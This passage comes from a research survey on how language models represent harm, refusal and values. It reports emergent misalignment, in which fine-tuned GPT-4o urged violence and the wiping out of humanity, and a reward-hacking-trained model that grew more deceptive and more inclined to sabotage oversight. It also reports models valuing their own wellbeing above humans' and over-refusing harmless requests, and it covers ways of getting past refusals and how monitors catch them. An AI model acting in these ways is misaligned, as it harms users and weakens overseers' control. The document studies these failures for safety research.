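where the $m$ terms are the average probe scores and $s$ is the spread of scores within each kind. Dividing the new $d'$ by the original one gives the share of the separation that survived. The table shows four of the comparisons. Its fourth column covers all of a model's fine-tuned versions, while the third and fifth cover only those with weakened refusal.

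| Model | Harmful requests answered before | Harmful requests answered after | Separation kept at the end of the request | Separation kept at the end of the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, light fine-tuning | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 1.00–1.06 | 0.27–0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning | 0.7% | 53.5–84.4% | 0.98–1.05 | 0.23–0.26 |
| Ministral-8B, light fine-tuning | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 1.00–1.07 | 0.44–0.49 |
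| Qwen3-32B, light fine-tuning | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 1.00–1.02 | 0.57–0.76 |

In every version, the original probe, applied at the end of the request, scored a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a harmless one at least 99.87% of the time. One version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 59% of harmful requests even though the probe could still identify them almost perfectly.

The change appeared a few tokens later, at the end of the input, where harmful requests had moved closer to harmless ones. Harmful requests still generally scored higher, but in the versions with weakened refusal the original cut-off missed a median of 39% of them, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request. Across all 138 versions, the more of the harmful requests a model answered, the less separation remained at the end of the input, with a rank correlation of −0.87.

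Some of this change is unrelated to harm, because a probe for request length also got worse at the end of the input, which means fine-tuning alters this position in general. But the harmfulness probe's decline matched the loss of refusal much more closely. Within each of the eight original models, the probe lost more of its separation in every version with weakened refusal than in any version where refusal was not weakened.

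Cao and colleagues note that their probes show what the activations contain, which may differ from what the model uses. There is also some doubt about what the probes detect, because the harmful requests came from safety tests and the harmless ones from collections of everyday instructions, so vocabulary alone might separate many of them. The result held for requests from new sources, though the probes were already weaker there. A set of requests like the four about the bomb and the alarm would be a better test, because a probe that only added up the harmfulness of separate words would fail on it.

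### One refusal or several

Changing only the target of a harmful request can change how often a model refuses it. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) made templates from 800 requests for demeaning or discriminatory text in an existing dataset, then inserted the names of 41 groups, one at a time. They tested three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. All three refused requests about Mexicans more often than those about Americans, Canadians or the French, and requests about Jews and Muslims more often than those about Taoists. The action was the same each time, so the difference must come from the group. These results don't show whether the models represent the requests they refuse less often as less harmful, or represent them as equally harmful but still refuse them less often.

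Models seem to represent many kinds of harm internally, but to share much of the refusal process across them. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) split the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B into features. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set. They then looked for features that influenced refusal in seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category, while others appeared in only some.

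The shared features had a stronger effect on refusal, so the researchers called them refusal features and called the others harm features. Harm features often became active on a word that indicated the harm, such as "bomb" in a request for steps to build one. Suppressing them reduced the activity of the refusal features by about half in both models, while suppressing a much larger random set of features reduced it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. This is consistent with the model first detecting a particular kind of harm and then activating a general refusal. However, the search started from features close to the refusal direction, so it could have missed representations of harm that have little to do with refusing.

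Zhao and colleagues describe the same pattern in a forum post, where harmfulness directions vary more between categories than refusal directions do. If refusal is largely shared across categories, training a model to answer one kind of harmful request could weaken its refusals of others, whether or not the harmful answers themselves depend on shared weights.

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed refusal directions for eleven sets of requests. Some sets involved crime or hate speech, while others contained requests that were incomplete, exceeded the model's abilities or treated the model as human. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, so they were related but far from identical.

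Pushing Gemma 2 9B along any of the eleven directions made it refuse at least 92% of requests, whether or not it should have. The style of the refusals depended on the direction. The direction from requests that treated the model as human produced replies stressing that it was not, while the direction from incomplete requests produced brief expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control over whether the model refuses and differ mainly in how it refuses.

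The agreement between the refusal rates is partly a ceiling effect, because most of the pushes made the models refuse nearly everything. The direction from incomplete requests was a clear exception in Qwen 7B, where it left refusals at the 50% that the researchers had built into the test. When they suppressed the direction for safety refusals, the models still refused roughly 30–50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Features found with a sparse autoencoder may explain why the directions are neither identical nor independent. The eleven kinds of refusal shared a small core of features, and each also had features of its own.

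The reason a model gives for refusing may come from a different source than the refusal. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals to reveal the model's own instructions. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for the two categories had a cosine similarity of 0.252. Suppressing features aligned with the harmful-request direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55%, while refusals to reveal instructions stayed at 100%. Suppressing features aligned with the other direction cut refusals to reveal instructions to 35% and refusals of harmful requests only to 95%.

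When the direction for harmful content was then added while the model was refusing to reveal its instructions, the model still refused more than 80% of the time, but its use of words about danger and illegality rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Adding random directions produced no more than 2.2 such words per 100 tokens. The reverse experiment had a much smaller effect. In another test, activating features linked to harmful content made the model decline to explain how to learn Spanish, which it called "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". Most tests used a small sample of 10 to 20 prompts, but the results suggest that a model's stated reason for refusing is weak evidence of what triggered the refusal.

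### Giving refusal a condition

Refusing is an action, and the request is its target. A refusal vector, like a function vector, does not encode what it should apply to. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024), a small Qwen model with an added refusal vector refused even to name two countries that use the euro.

Their solution was to store the condition for refusing separately from the refusal. They built a condition vector $c$ from the difference between, for example, harmful and harmless prompts, and a behaviour vector $v$ from the difference between refusals and helpful replies. In its basic form, the method changes an activation $h$ as follows:

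$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha v & \text{if } s(h) > \theta \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{where} \qquad s(h) = \frac{|h \cdot c|}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert c \rVert}$$

The score $s(h)$ measures how closely the activation matches the condition, $\theta$ is the threshold for a match, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. The table shows the effect on three models.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
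|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

Because the two vectors are separate, a developer can change the rule without changing the refusal. Lee and colleagues wrote rules such as "refuse if the request involves hate speech or asks for a legal opinion". They could also reverse a condition so that a health assistant would refuse everything except health questions. This worked better when the permitted topic was very different from the refused ones.

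The method is an engineered version of separate parts with binding, in which the threshold test links the refusal to the requests it should cover. It shows that a model's activations contain enough information to support such a link, but not that models build one themselves. The conditions were also broad ones, such as a topic or harmfulness in general. A vector that detects requests about bombs might not distinguish a request to arm a bomb from a request to disarm one.

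### A judgment that refusal may ignore

When a model's activations indicate that a request is harmful but the model doesn't refuse, another system can use those activations to detect the harm. Zhao and colleagues' Latent Guard does this with activations from the end of the request. With Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion to get past the model's refusals, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. It can also detect over-refusals, when the model declines a request that its activations place among the harmless ones. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that after fine-tuning, a monitor using activations from the end of the request would miss few harmful requests, while one using activations from the end of the input with its original cut-off could miss many.

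The same separation means a model can pass a test of whether it recognises harm and still comply with harmful requests. Developers who fine-tune a model therefore need to test its refusals again, even if the new data are harmless and the model's judgments of harm haven't changed.

*HARC* (2026) proposes fine-tuning models to couple their harmfulness and refusal directions in both the prompt and the response. Its abstract reports better safety without a loss of general ability. A tighter link should make refusal harder to lose, but it would also make refusal depend more on the model's judgment of harm. If that judgment responds to the word "kill" instead of to who or what the user wants to kill, coupling would cause more mistaken refusals.

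## How values attach to different people, animals and activities

Models refuse to demean some groups more often than others, but a refusal rate doesn't show how a model values the groups. Suppose a model would rather prevent a person's death than a pig's. It could have one value, preventing death, and give it more weight when the target is a person. Or it could have learned separate attitudes to human deaths and pig deaths. In the first case, raising the weight on pigs should change every choice that affects them. In the second, training the model to object to slaughter might not change its views on cages.

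### Value times weight

If the model uses weights, the strength of its preference for an action $a$ on a target $t$ is a product:

$$U(a,t) = v(a)\,w(t)$$

Here $v(a)$ is the value of what the action achieves and $w(t)$ is the weight of the target. In this invented example, preventing death has a value of 10 and preventing pain has a value of 2. People have a weight of 4 and pigs have a weight of 1.

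| | Person | Pig, if the model uses weights | Pig, if the model has separate attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing death | 40 | 10 | 3 |
| Preventing pain | 8 | 2 | 6 |

If a model multiplies each value by a weight for the target, preventing death matters five times as much as preventing pain for every target. The last column shows a model that, like many people, accepts killing pigs but objects to hurting them. No single weight could turn 40 and 8 into 3 and 6, so this interaction between action and target would be evidence against the model multiplying values by weights.

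Real ratings are harder to interpret because a scale from 1 to 7 compresses large differences at its ends, so the ratios can be unequal even if the model uses weights. But neither multiplying by a positive weight nor compressing the scale can reverse the order of two actions. A reversal, as in the last column, is therefore much stronger evidence against weights than unequal ratios are.

### Exchange rates between lives

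Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure how much models value different targets. They described two outcomes, asked which one the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question in both orders, then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. In their model, the utility of an outcome $x$ varies around a mean $m_x$ with variance $s_x^2$. The probability of preferring $x$ to $y$ depends on the gap between the two means, measured against their combined spread:

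$$p_{xy} = \Phi(g/s), \qquad g = m_x - m_y, \qquad s^2 = s_x^2 + s_y^2.$$

The function $\Phi$ gives 50% when the means are equal and approaches 100% as $x$ pulls ahead.

To compare lives, they varied the number $N$ of lives from each country $X$ and fitted a curve for each country:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

On such a curve, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. The exchange rate between two countries comes from finding the numbers of lives with equal utility. If both curves have the same slope $a$, the rate is

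$$\frac{N_X}{N_Y} = e^{(b_Y - b_X)/a}.$$

The February 2025 results from Mazeika and colleagues attracted attention because GPT-4o appeared willing to trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. It put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers report that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

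A tenfold exchange rate can come from a small difference between countries. If $a$ is 1, the two intercepts must differ by 2.3 to produce it, but if $a$ is 0.1, a difference of 0.23 is enough. A low slope $a$ means that the number of lives at stake has little effect on the model's choices. So an extreme exchange rate may reflect low sensitivity to numbers more than a strong preference between countries.

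The answer format also affects the results. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) gave GPT-4o similar comparisons on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, and the model consistently valued lives equally. On a four-point scale without the midpoint, a hierarchy of countries appeared. The neutral option may have let GPT-4o give the socially acceptable answer, or the forced choice may have turned a trivial preference into a ranking. Either way, the hierarchy is a poor guide to what the model would do when it can treat people equally.

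Exchange rates also cannot show whether the model uses weights. If a model gave each country's lives a fixed weight, all the curves would have the same slope and differ only in their intercepts. Mazeika and colleagues let each curve have its own slope, so the curves could fit well even if the model didn't use weights. Comparing lives with lives also involves only one kind of good, but distinguishing weights from separate attitudes requires at least two actions, as in the table about pigs.

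### Values in a news article and a Reddit post

A weight helps predict behaviour only if it stays much the same across tasks. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (June 2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues tested whether weights are stable in this way in five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose between pairs of outcomes while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and also with no context. They could reason briefly before choosing.

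Across all 50 outcomes, the rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 means the same order. Saving a life stayed above receiving money, which stayed above going into debt. The order was less stable within some categories. The second column of figures is an average across models, using the two contexts that disagreed most for each model.

| Category | Average correlation between contexts | Correlation between the least similar contexts |
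|---|---|---|
| Human life | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Animals | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Money | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| The AI's own survival and values | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| AI resources and access | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| World events | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The human-life category covered deaths averted and years of life added in seven regions of the world, so much of its order depends on how the model ranks the regions. Outcomes within a category tend to be close in utility, so even a small shift can reorder them. The reordering is therefore only weak evidence that values are stable and the weights on targets are not. Still, the shifts were more than noise, since 60.8% of outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least two contexts. In a related test on rankings of countries, changing the context made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 10% for rewording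 the question.

Trhlik and colleagues also found that exchange rates changed with context. For a typical pair of outcomes, the largest rate in any context was 2.47 times the smallest, and for money against human life it was 1.89 times. These rates are ratios between the utilities of two fixed outcomes, with "no change" set to zero, so they don't show how far GPT-4o's ten-to-one figure would move. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven regions. When writing a video blog, it did so for two regions, and in the other contexts for none.

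### Mistakes that look like preferences

A model's choice can also misrepresent its preference because the model chose badly. Suppose a model shares a fishery with another player for several rounds. If it takes too many fish in the first round, it may care little about the other player, or it may not have looked ahead.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, jointly estimate what a model values and how imperfectly it chooses, using the same decisions for both. One part of their method is a utility function covering the model's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The other part describes how the model turns those preferences into actions. For example, the value of action $a$ in state $s$ is

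$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta U + \delta\, V(s')\right],$$

where $\Delta U$ is the immediate change in utility, $V(s')$ is the best the model can expect from the next state, and $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. At $\delta = 0$, a model that cares a great deal about the other player will still overfish if the damage comes later. Further parameters allow for inconsistent choices, repeating the last action, and occasional choices that have nothing to do with the payoffs.

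The researchers gave models 24 different personas and observed them in three social dilemmas, including one about a shared resource. They also estimated the models' preferences with 15 standard tests from behavioural economics. These preferences did not consistently predict behaviour in the dilemmas, but preferences fitted to choices in one dilemma helped predict choices in the others. Some of that success may come from stable habits of planning instead of stable concern for others. The failure of the standard tests is a reason for caution about exchange rates, which are also estimated by asking a model to choose between described outcomes. The weight a model gives another person's welfare in those choices may differ from the weight it gives when it has something to lose.

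### The same act with a different victim

In a behavioural test reported in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) asked GPT-4 whether it was acceptable to abuse or torture a woman or a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), it always gave 1 for abusing a woman but averaged 4.2 for abusing a man. For torture, the victim's gender made little difference. The bias disappeared when they asked GPT-4 to rank moral violations directly.

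In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) asked ten newer models the same questions, 50 times each. The table gives the average ratings for five of them.

| Model | Abuse a woman | Abuse a man | Torture a woman | Torture a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 5.44 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 5.08 | 6.88 |
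| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.87 | 7.00 | 6.74 | 7.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.79 | 5.06 | 5.00 | 5.10 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 objects to one combination and accepts the other three, which strongly suggests a separate attitude toward that combination, but weights could also produce these ratings. Suppose the model scores abuse as 3 and torture as 2, gives women a weight of 3 and men a weight of 2, and objects when the product is above 7. Abusing a woman then scores 9, while the other combinations score 6, 6 and 4. A model that treats abuse as worse than torture in general would be strange, but these ratings don't rule it out.

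GPT-5.5's ratings are better evidence of an interaction, though less dramatic. The model rated torture 0.18 points more acceptable than abuse when the victim was a woman, and abuse 0.66 points more acceptable than torture when the victim was a man. Positive weights cannot reverse the order like this. However, the differences are small and are two of many comparisons in the study, so the reversal needs repeating. The word "abuse" may also refer to different acts in the two cases, since a model could take it to mean sexual violence when the victim is a woman and something milder when the victim is a man.

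Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot always answered 1, and DeepSeek V4-Flash always answered 7. These three models may weigh women and men equally, or they may weigh them differently but have no room on the scale to give a more extreme rating. Refusals can also hide a difference, because the averages leave them out. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 16 of the 50 questions about abusing a woman and none of the other questions.

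*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested whether six models would report crimes of varying severity by people of varying closeness, from strangers to family. All six reported more often when the crime was worse and less often when the offender was closer. These results fit well with a model multiplying by a weight for closeness, but a model that added a penalty for closeness instead would show the same pattern.

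Comparing different goods could show whether the weight a model gives a country depends on what is at stake. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) asked five models how much compensation people in different countries should get for waiting. Relative to what national income would predict, the models tended to undervalue time in Asia and South America, and in Oceania they set compensation above the prediction for an average of 64.5% of countries. GPT-4o's exchange rates had put lives in Pakistan and China above American ones. A model that ranked countries differently for lives and for time would not be using a single weight per country, but these two studies can't establish that any model does this, because they used different methods.

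### Animals

In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues asked four models to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating various animals. The models went along with the phrase 59.4% of the time on average when the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, but objected 95% of the time when it was a cat, dog or dolphin.

The researchers also gave seven models a choice between two sinking boats. The models nearly always saved one human over as many as 100 dogs or 100 pigs, a much stronger preference than adults or children showed in earlier studies. A third experiment suggests that this preference does not come from a very large weight on being human. In that experiment, a human and a chimpanzee needed the same medicine, and the prompt described the cognitive capacity of each. When their capacities were equal, all seven models were indifferent between them. When the chimpanzee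 was more capable, five models favoured the chimpanzee and two were indifferent. People in an earlier study favoured the human in every case.

Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that models give weight to cognitive capacity instead of species. If so, a model could work out how much an animal matters from its properties, even if the species is unfamiliar, instead of storing a value for every animal. The prompts may have created some of this effect by drawing attention to capacity.

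Capacity does not easily explain why the models treat eating a pig as acceptable but not eating a cat. They seem to have learned a custom about which animals people eat, so their attitude depends on the particular combination of action and target. The boat dilemmas might have shown whether the models also treat dogs and pigs differently when the action is rescue, but they chose the human so consistently that a difference would have been hard to detect. A choice between a boat of dogs and a boat of pigs would be more informative.

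A model may also react to a target regardless of the question. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied reward models, which score responses during chatbot training. They had the models score every word and word piece in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In some models, words for minority groups scored among the lowest, alongside words for violent crimes or fragments of code. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear disproportionately in unsafe examples in the training data. Such a penalty would attach to the word itself, independently of any action. However, a low score can simply mean that a word is a poor answer, and many words scored badly both on this kind of question and on one about the worst thing ever.

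### Evaluations inside the model

These findings all concern behaviour, and either weights or separate attitudes could produce the same choices. The evidence about representation comes mostly from activities a model might do, rather than people or animals it might affect.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. To get a vector for each emotion, the researchers averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They do not claim that these vectors show that the model feels anything.

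They then asked Claude to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and turned the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Scores tended to be higher for activities whose words activated the "blissful" vector more strongly, with a correlation of 0.71. The correlation for the "hostile" vector was −0.74.

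To test whether the vectors affect preferences, the researchers added a vector to the words describing half of the activities and left the other half alone. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with an even chance of being preferred over another would then have about a 77% chance with the "blissful" vector and a 15% chance with the "hostile" one.

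The "blissful" vector contains nothing about spreadsheets, but adding it at the words "format data into tables" makes the model prefer that activity to its rival. The evaluation and its target are linked by their shared position in the text, and later attention heads that attend to those words presumably pick up both together. This is a simple way to attach the same evaluation to different targets. It also avoids the problem with refusal vectors, which can make a model refuse everything when added throughout a prompt.

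Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found a similar effect with a vector taken from choices instead of emotions. They trained a linear probe to predict how much Gemma-3-27B preferred each of several thousand tasks. Its predictions correlated at 0.87 with the model's preferences on new tasks, and at 0.83 on topics absent from the probe's training. When the researchers added the probe's direction at one task's words and subtracted it at the other's, the model's chance of choosing the first task rose to about 99%. Reversing the signs reduced that chance to about 1%, and random directions had no effect.

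Scores along the direction also depend on the model's persona. Harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower than harmless ones with Gemma's usual persona, but 1.15 points higher with an evil persona. A fixed attitude to each task would not have reversed, so the model seems to evaluate tasks in context and then represent the result along much the same direction.

A shared direction is consistent with value times weight, but separate attitudes could use it too, just as two shops can set their prices in different ways and still use the same currency. Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to read utilities from activations, and those probes became more accurate as models grew larger. But they predicted the utility of a whole outcome, such as saving a certain number of lives in a certain country, so they don't show how the model arrived at that utility.

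### Whose emotion it is

A model that applies values to people must also keep track of how each person feels. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the emotion vectors mostly reflect the emotion that matters for the current phrase, whoever it belongs to, rather than tracking each person's feelings continuously. Sofroniew and colleagues trained another probe to find a character's lasting emotional state, including when the character was hiding it or discussing something else. It did well on dialogues similar to its training data, but the passages that activated it most in ordinary text had little to do with emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of that data.

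The model can still recover an individual's emotion when the text returns to that person. The researchers wrote 16 passages in which one person felt one emotion and a second person felt another, then mentioned both people again. At each new mention, the representation of that person's emotion became active in the later layers, while the other person's stayed low. The model had therefore bound each emotion to the person who felt it, perhaps through something like a binding ID.

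In conversations, the model distinguishes the current speaker from the other speaker. The researchers trained separate probes for the user's and the assistant's emotions on each one's turns. The vectors for the current speaker's emotions were very similar whether the user or the assistant was speaking, and so were the vectors for the other speaker's emotions. But the current speaker's vectors were nearly perpendicular to the other speaker's. The same pattern appeared when the researchers replaced the user and the assistant with two ordinary characters.

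The model therefore has one direction for "the speaker is afraid" and another for "the other one is afraid", but none specifically for "the assistant is afraid". Each direction applies to a different character when the turn changes, so a monitor that detected fear along the first direction would have to check whose turn it was to tell who was afraid.

### Changing the weight on a target

None of these experiments changed a weight and then checked whether the new weight applied to other actions. A possible starting point is *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), which used 73 pairs of slightly different prompts ending in "is morally". In all 14 models it tested, copying the output of certain attention heads from one prompt to the other changed the moral answer. Using the same method on pairs that differ only in the victim could show where in the model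 the victim affects the judgment.

Researchers could then look for a direction that tracks how much a model's choices about preventing death favour each of many targets. Using many targets matters because the difference between "person" and "pig" alone would include everything else the model represents about people and pigs. They could add that direction at "pig" in a choice about preventing pain. The model should now give more priority to preventing pigs' pain as well if it has one weight for pigs, but only its choices about their deaths should change if it has separate attitudes to their deaths and pain.

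## Whether learned harm spreads to new targets

Developers usually change a model's values by training it on examples that each combine an action with a target. Suppose a letting agency fine-tunes a chatbot on replies that mislead tenants about their rights. The model might learn to mislead people, to treat tenants badly, to do only what the examples show, or to behave badly in general. All four fit the training data, so researchers can tell them apart only by testing the model on people and actions that the examples left out.

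The simplest test compares four combinations of act and target. A researcher trains the model on one harmful act against one target, then tests that act and a new act, such as leaking private data, on both the original target and a new target, such as hospital patients.

| What the model learned | Misleads tenants (trained) | Misleads patients | Leaks tenants' data | Leaks patients' data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
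| A portable act | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A fused pair of act and target | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hostility to the target | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A generally bad persona | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Real results would be rates, which the researcher would compare with those of a model trained on honest replies to the same tenants. The last column helps distinguish a model with a bad persona from one that learned both to mislead people and to act against tenants. Both would do harm in the first three columns, but the second model's two lessons would not lead it to leak patients' data.

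### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested violence as a way to make quick money, told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity. When narrow training leads to broad bad behaviour like this, it is called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which experts did not predict the result.

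Training on data other than code can also cause emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced it by training GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. When asked for ways to make money fast, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice about the same subjects had no such effect. Reinforcement learning also caused emergent misalignment in a reasoning model, although a reward is a single number and carries far less information about how to behave than a written example does.

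Robbing a bank is a new act against a new target, so this answer belongs in the last column of the table, where only the generally bad persona predicts harm. The spread was narrower when Wang and colleagues trained a model on real coding tasks in which it had exploited flaws in the scoring. The model became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but it did not become broadly misaligned.

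### Why the narrow lesson is harder to learn

Soligo and colleagues showed that a model can learn to give bad medical advice while answering other questions normally, but that ordinary training tends to make it misaligned on other topics too. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, their model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. When they mixed in good advice on other topics, the model still became broadly misaligned with only a sixth of the data being bad advice. With one bad example for every 12 good ones, the general misalignment disappeared, but the model then also gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

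The researchers got the narrow behaviour by penalising any change outside medicine. They minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_\theta(\text{bad answer} \mid \text{medical question}) + \lambda\, D(p_\theta, p_{\text{chat}}).$$

The first term is the usual training loss, which is high when the model gives the training answer a low probability. In the second, $D$ is the KL divergence, which measures how much the fine-tuned model's output probabilities differ from the original chat model's on non-medical questions. $\lambda$ sets the size of this penalty. With a large penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

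With a smaller penalty, the model sometimes gave no misaligned answers at first, but it became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the change that training had made. It had learned the general behaviour too weakly for the test to detect.

To find out why training favours the general solution, the researchers compared the two solutions on efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if a small change to the model achieves a low training loss. They rescaled each learned change to a range of sizes and measured the loss at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss, usually with a smaller change.

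Stability is how well a solution withstands disturbance. The researchers replaced the learned parameters $x$ with

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y,$$

where $y$ is random noise perpendicular to $x$ and $\varepsilon$ sets the amount of noise. As $\varepsilon$ grew, the loss rose faster for the narrow solution in every setup they tried. The narrow solution also failed to last. When they removed the penalty and continued training on the same medical data, the model became generally misaligned.

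One of the researchers compared the model to a child who often sees a parent punch doctors. The child will probably learn to hit people in general, because hitting only doctors would require an extra rule about whom to spare. That rule can be hard to learn even if the child almost always recognises a doctor.

In an invented example, a model with the narrow rule gives the bad answer a probability of 0.95 on 99 medical questions, but only 0.001 on one question that it does not recognise as medical. A model with the general rule gives the bad answer a probability of 0.90 every time. Their average losses are

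$$-\tfrac{1}{100}\left(99\ln 0.95 + \ln 0.001\right) \approx 0.120 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\ln 0.90 \approx 0.105.$$

The general rule has the lower loss although it does worse on 99 of the 100 questions.

This explanation is a hypothesis, and there is a good objection to it. Models recognise medical questions well, and a model could treat every borderline case as medical. It might then give bad dental advice, but that would not lead it to praise Hitler. The experiments with mixed data also suggest that another factor is involved, since training on good advice about other topics should have penalised the general rule.

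Learned harm may spread to new targets because the model already has an efficient way to represent bad behaviour in general. In the text that models learn from, a character who does one cruel thing often does others. Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution affected how the model processes pretraining-like text more than the narrow one did. This finding fits the idea but does not explain where the representation came from.

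### Shared causes inside the model

If different kinds of bad training all use the same representation, removing it should reduce misaligned answers whatever the training topic. Soligo and colleagues tested this in Qwen2.5-14B. In a version trained on bad medical advice, they subtracted the average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers. They then removed the resulting direction from another version, trained on reckless advice about extreme sports, and its rate of misaligned answers fell from 20.2% to 4.5%.

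The medical training also taught the model something specific to medicine. In a version with nine small trainable components, two seemed to specialise in medical misalignment, while six others tracked misalignment on other topics. A direction computed only from answers about gender made all of the model's misaligned answers sexist. This direction may have combined general misalignment with the topic of gender, which would be one way for a general tendency to harm to acquire a particular target.

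Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder that had 2.1 million features. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after training on bad advice, then steered the model with each. They called the most effective one the toxic persona feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Explicit references to such a character, for example a "bad boy" persona, sometimes appeared in the reasoning of reasoning models trained to give bad answers.

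Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakened features that protect against misalignment. OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that the feature whose activity fell most was normally strongest at the start of the assistant's reply and seemed to represent the assistant's usual character. Restoring it brought the misalignment score below 1% in every fine-tuned model. But many of the protective features had little effect when researchers suppressed them in the original model, so losing the assistant's usual character is probably not enough to produce a malicious one.

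Like the tag that models put on a removed object, a persona feature does not represent the target of the action. If training on examples of harm to tenants strengthens the feature, the model would need some other representation to confine the harm to tenants.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for shared causes in the weights instead of the activations. For each weight $W$, they estimated how much it helps the model produce a harmful answer:

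$$I(W) = W\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the harmful answer. If a weight's score is negative, setting that weight to zero should raise the loss and make the answer less likely. The researchers removed the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. They needed to remove only about 0.0005–0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

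After pruning, the models produced far less harmful text, even under attacks designed to bypass their refusals. Removing weights identified from malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. To keep the categories separate, the researchers excluded requests that fit more than one, such as a request for malware that steals personal data. The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger. However, they refused harmless finance questions more often, so the removal was not perfectly selective.

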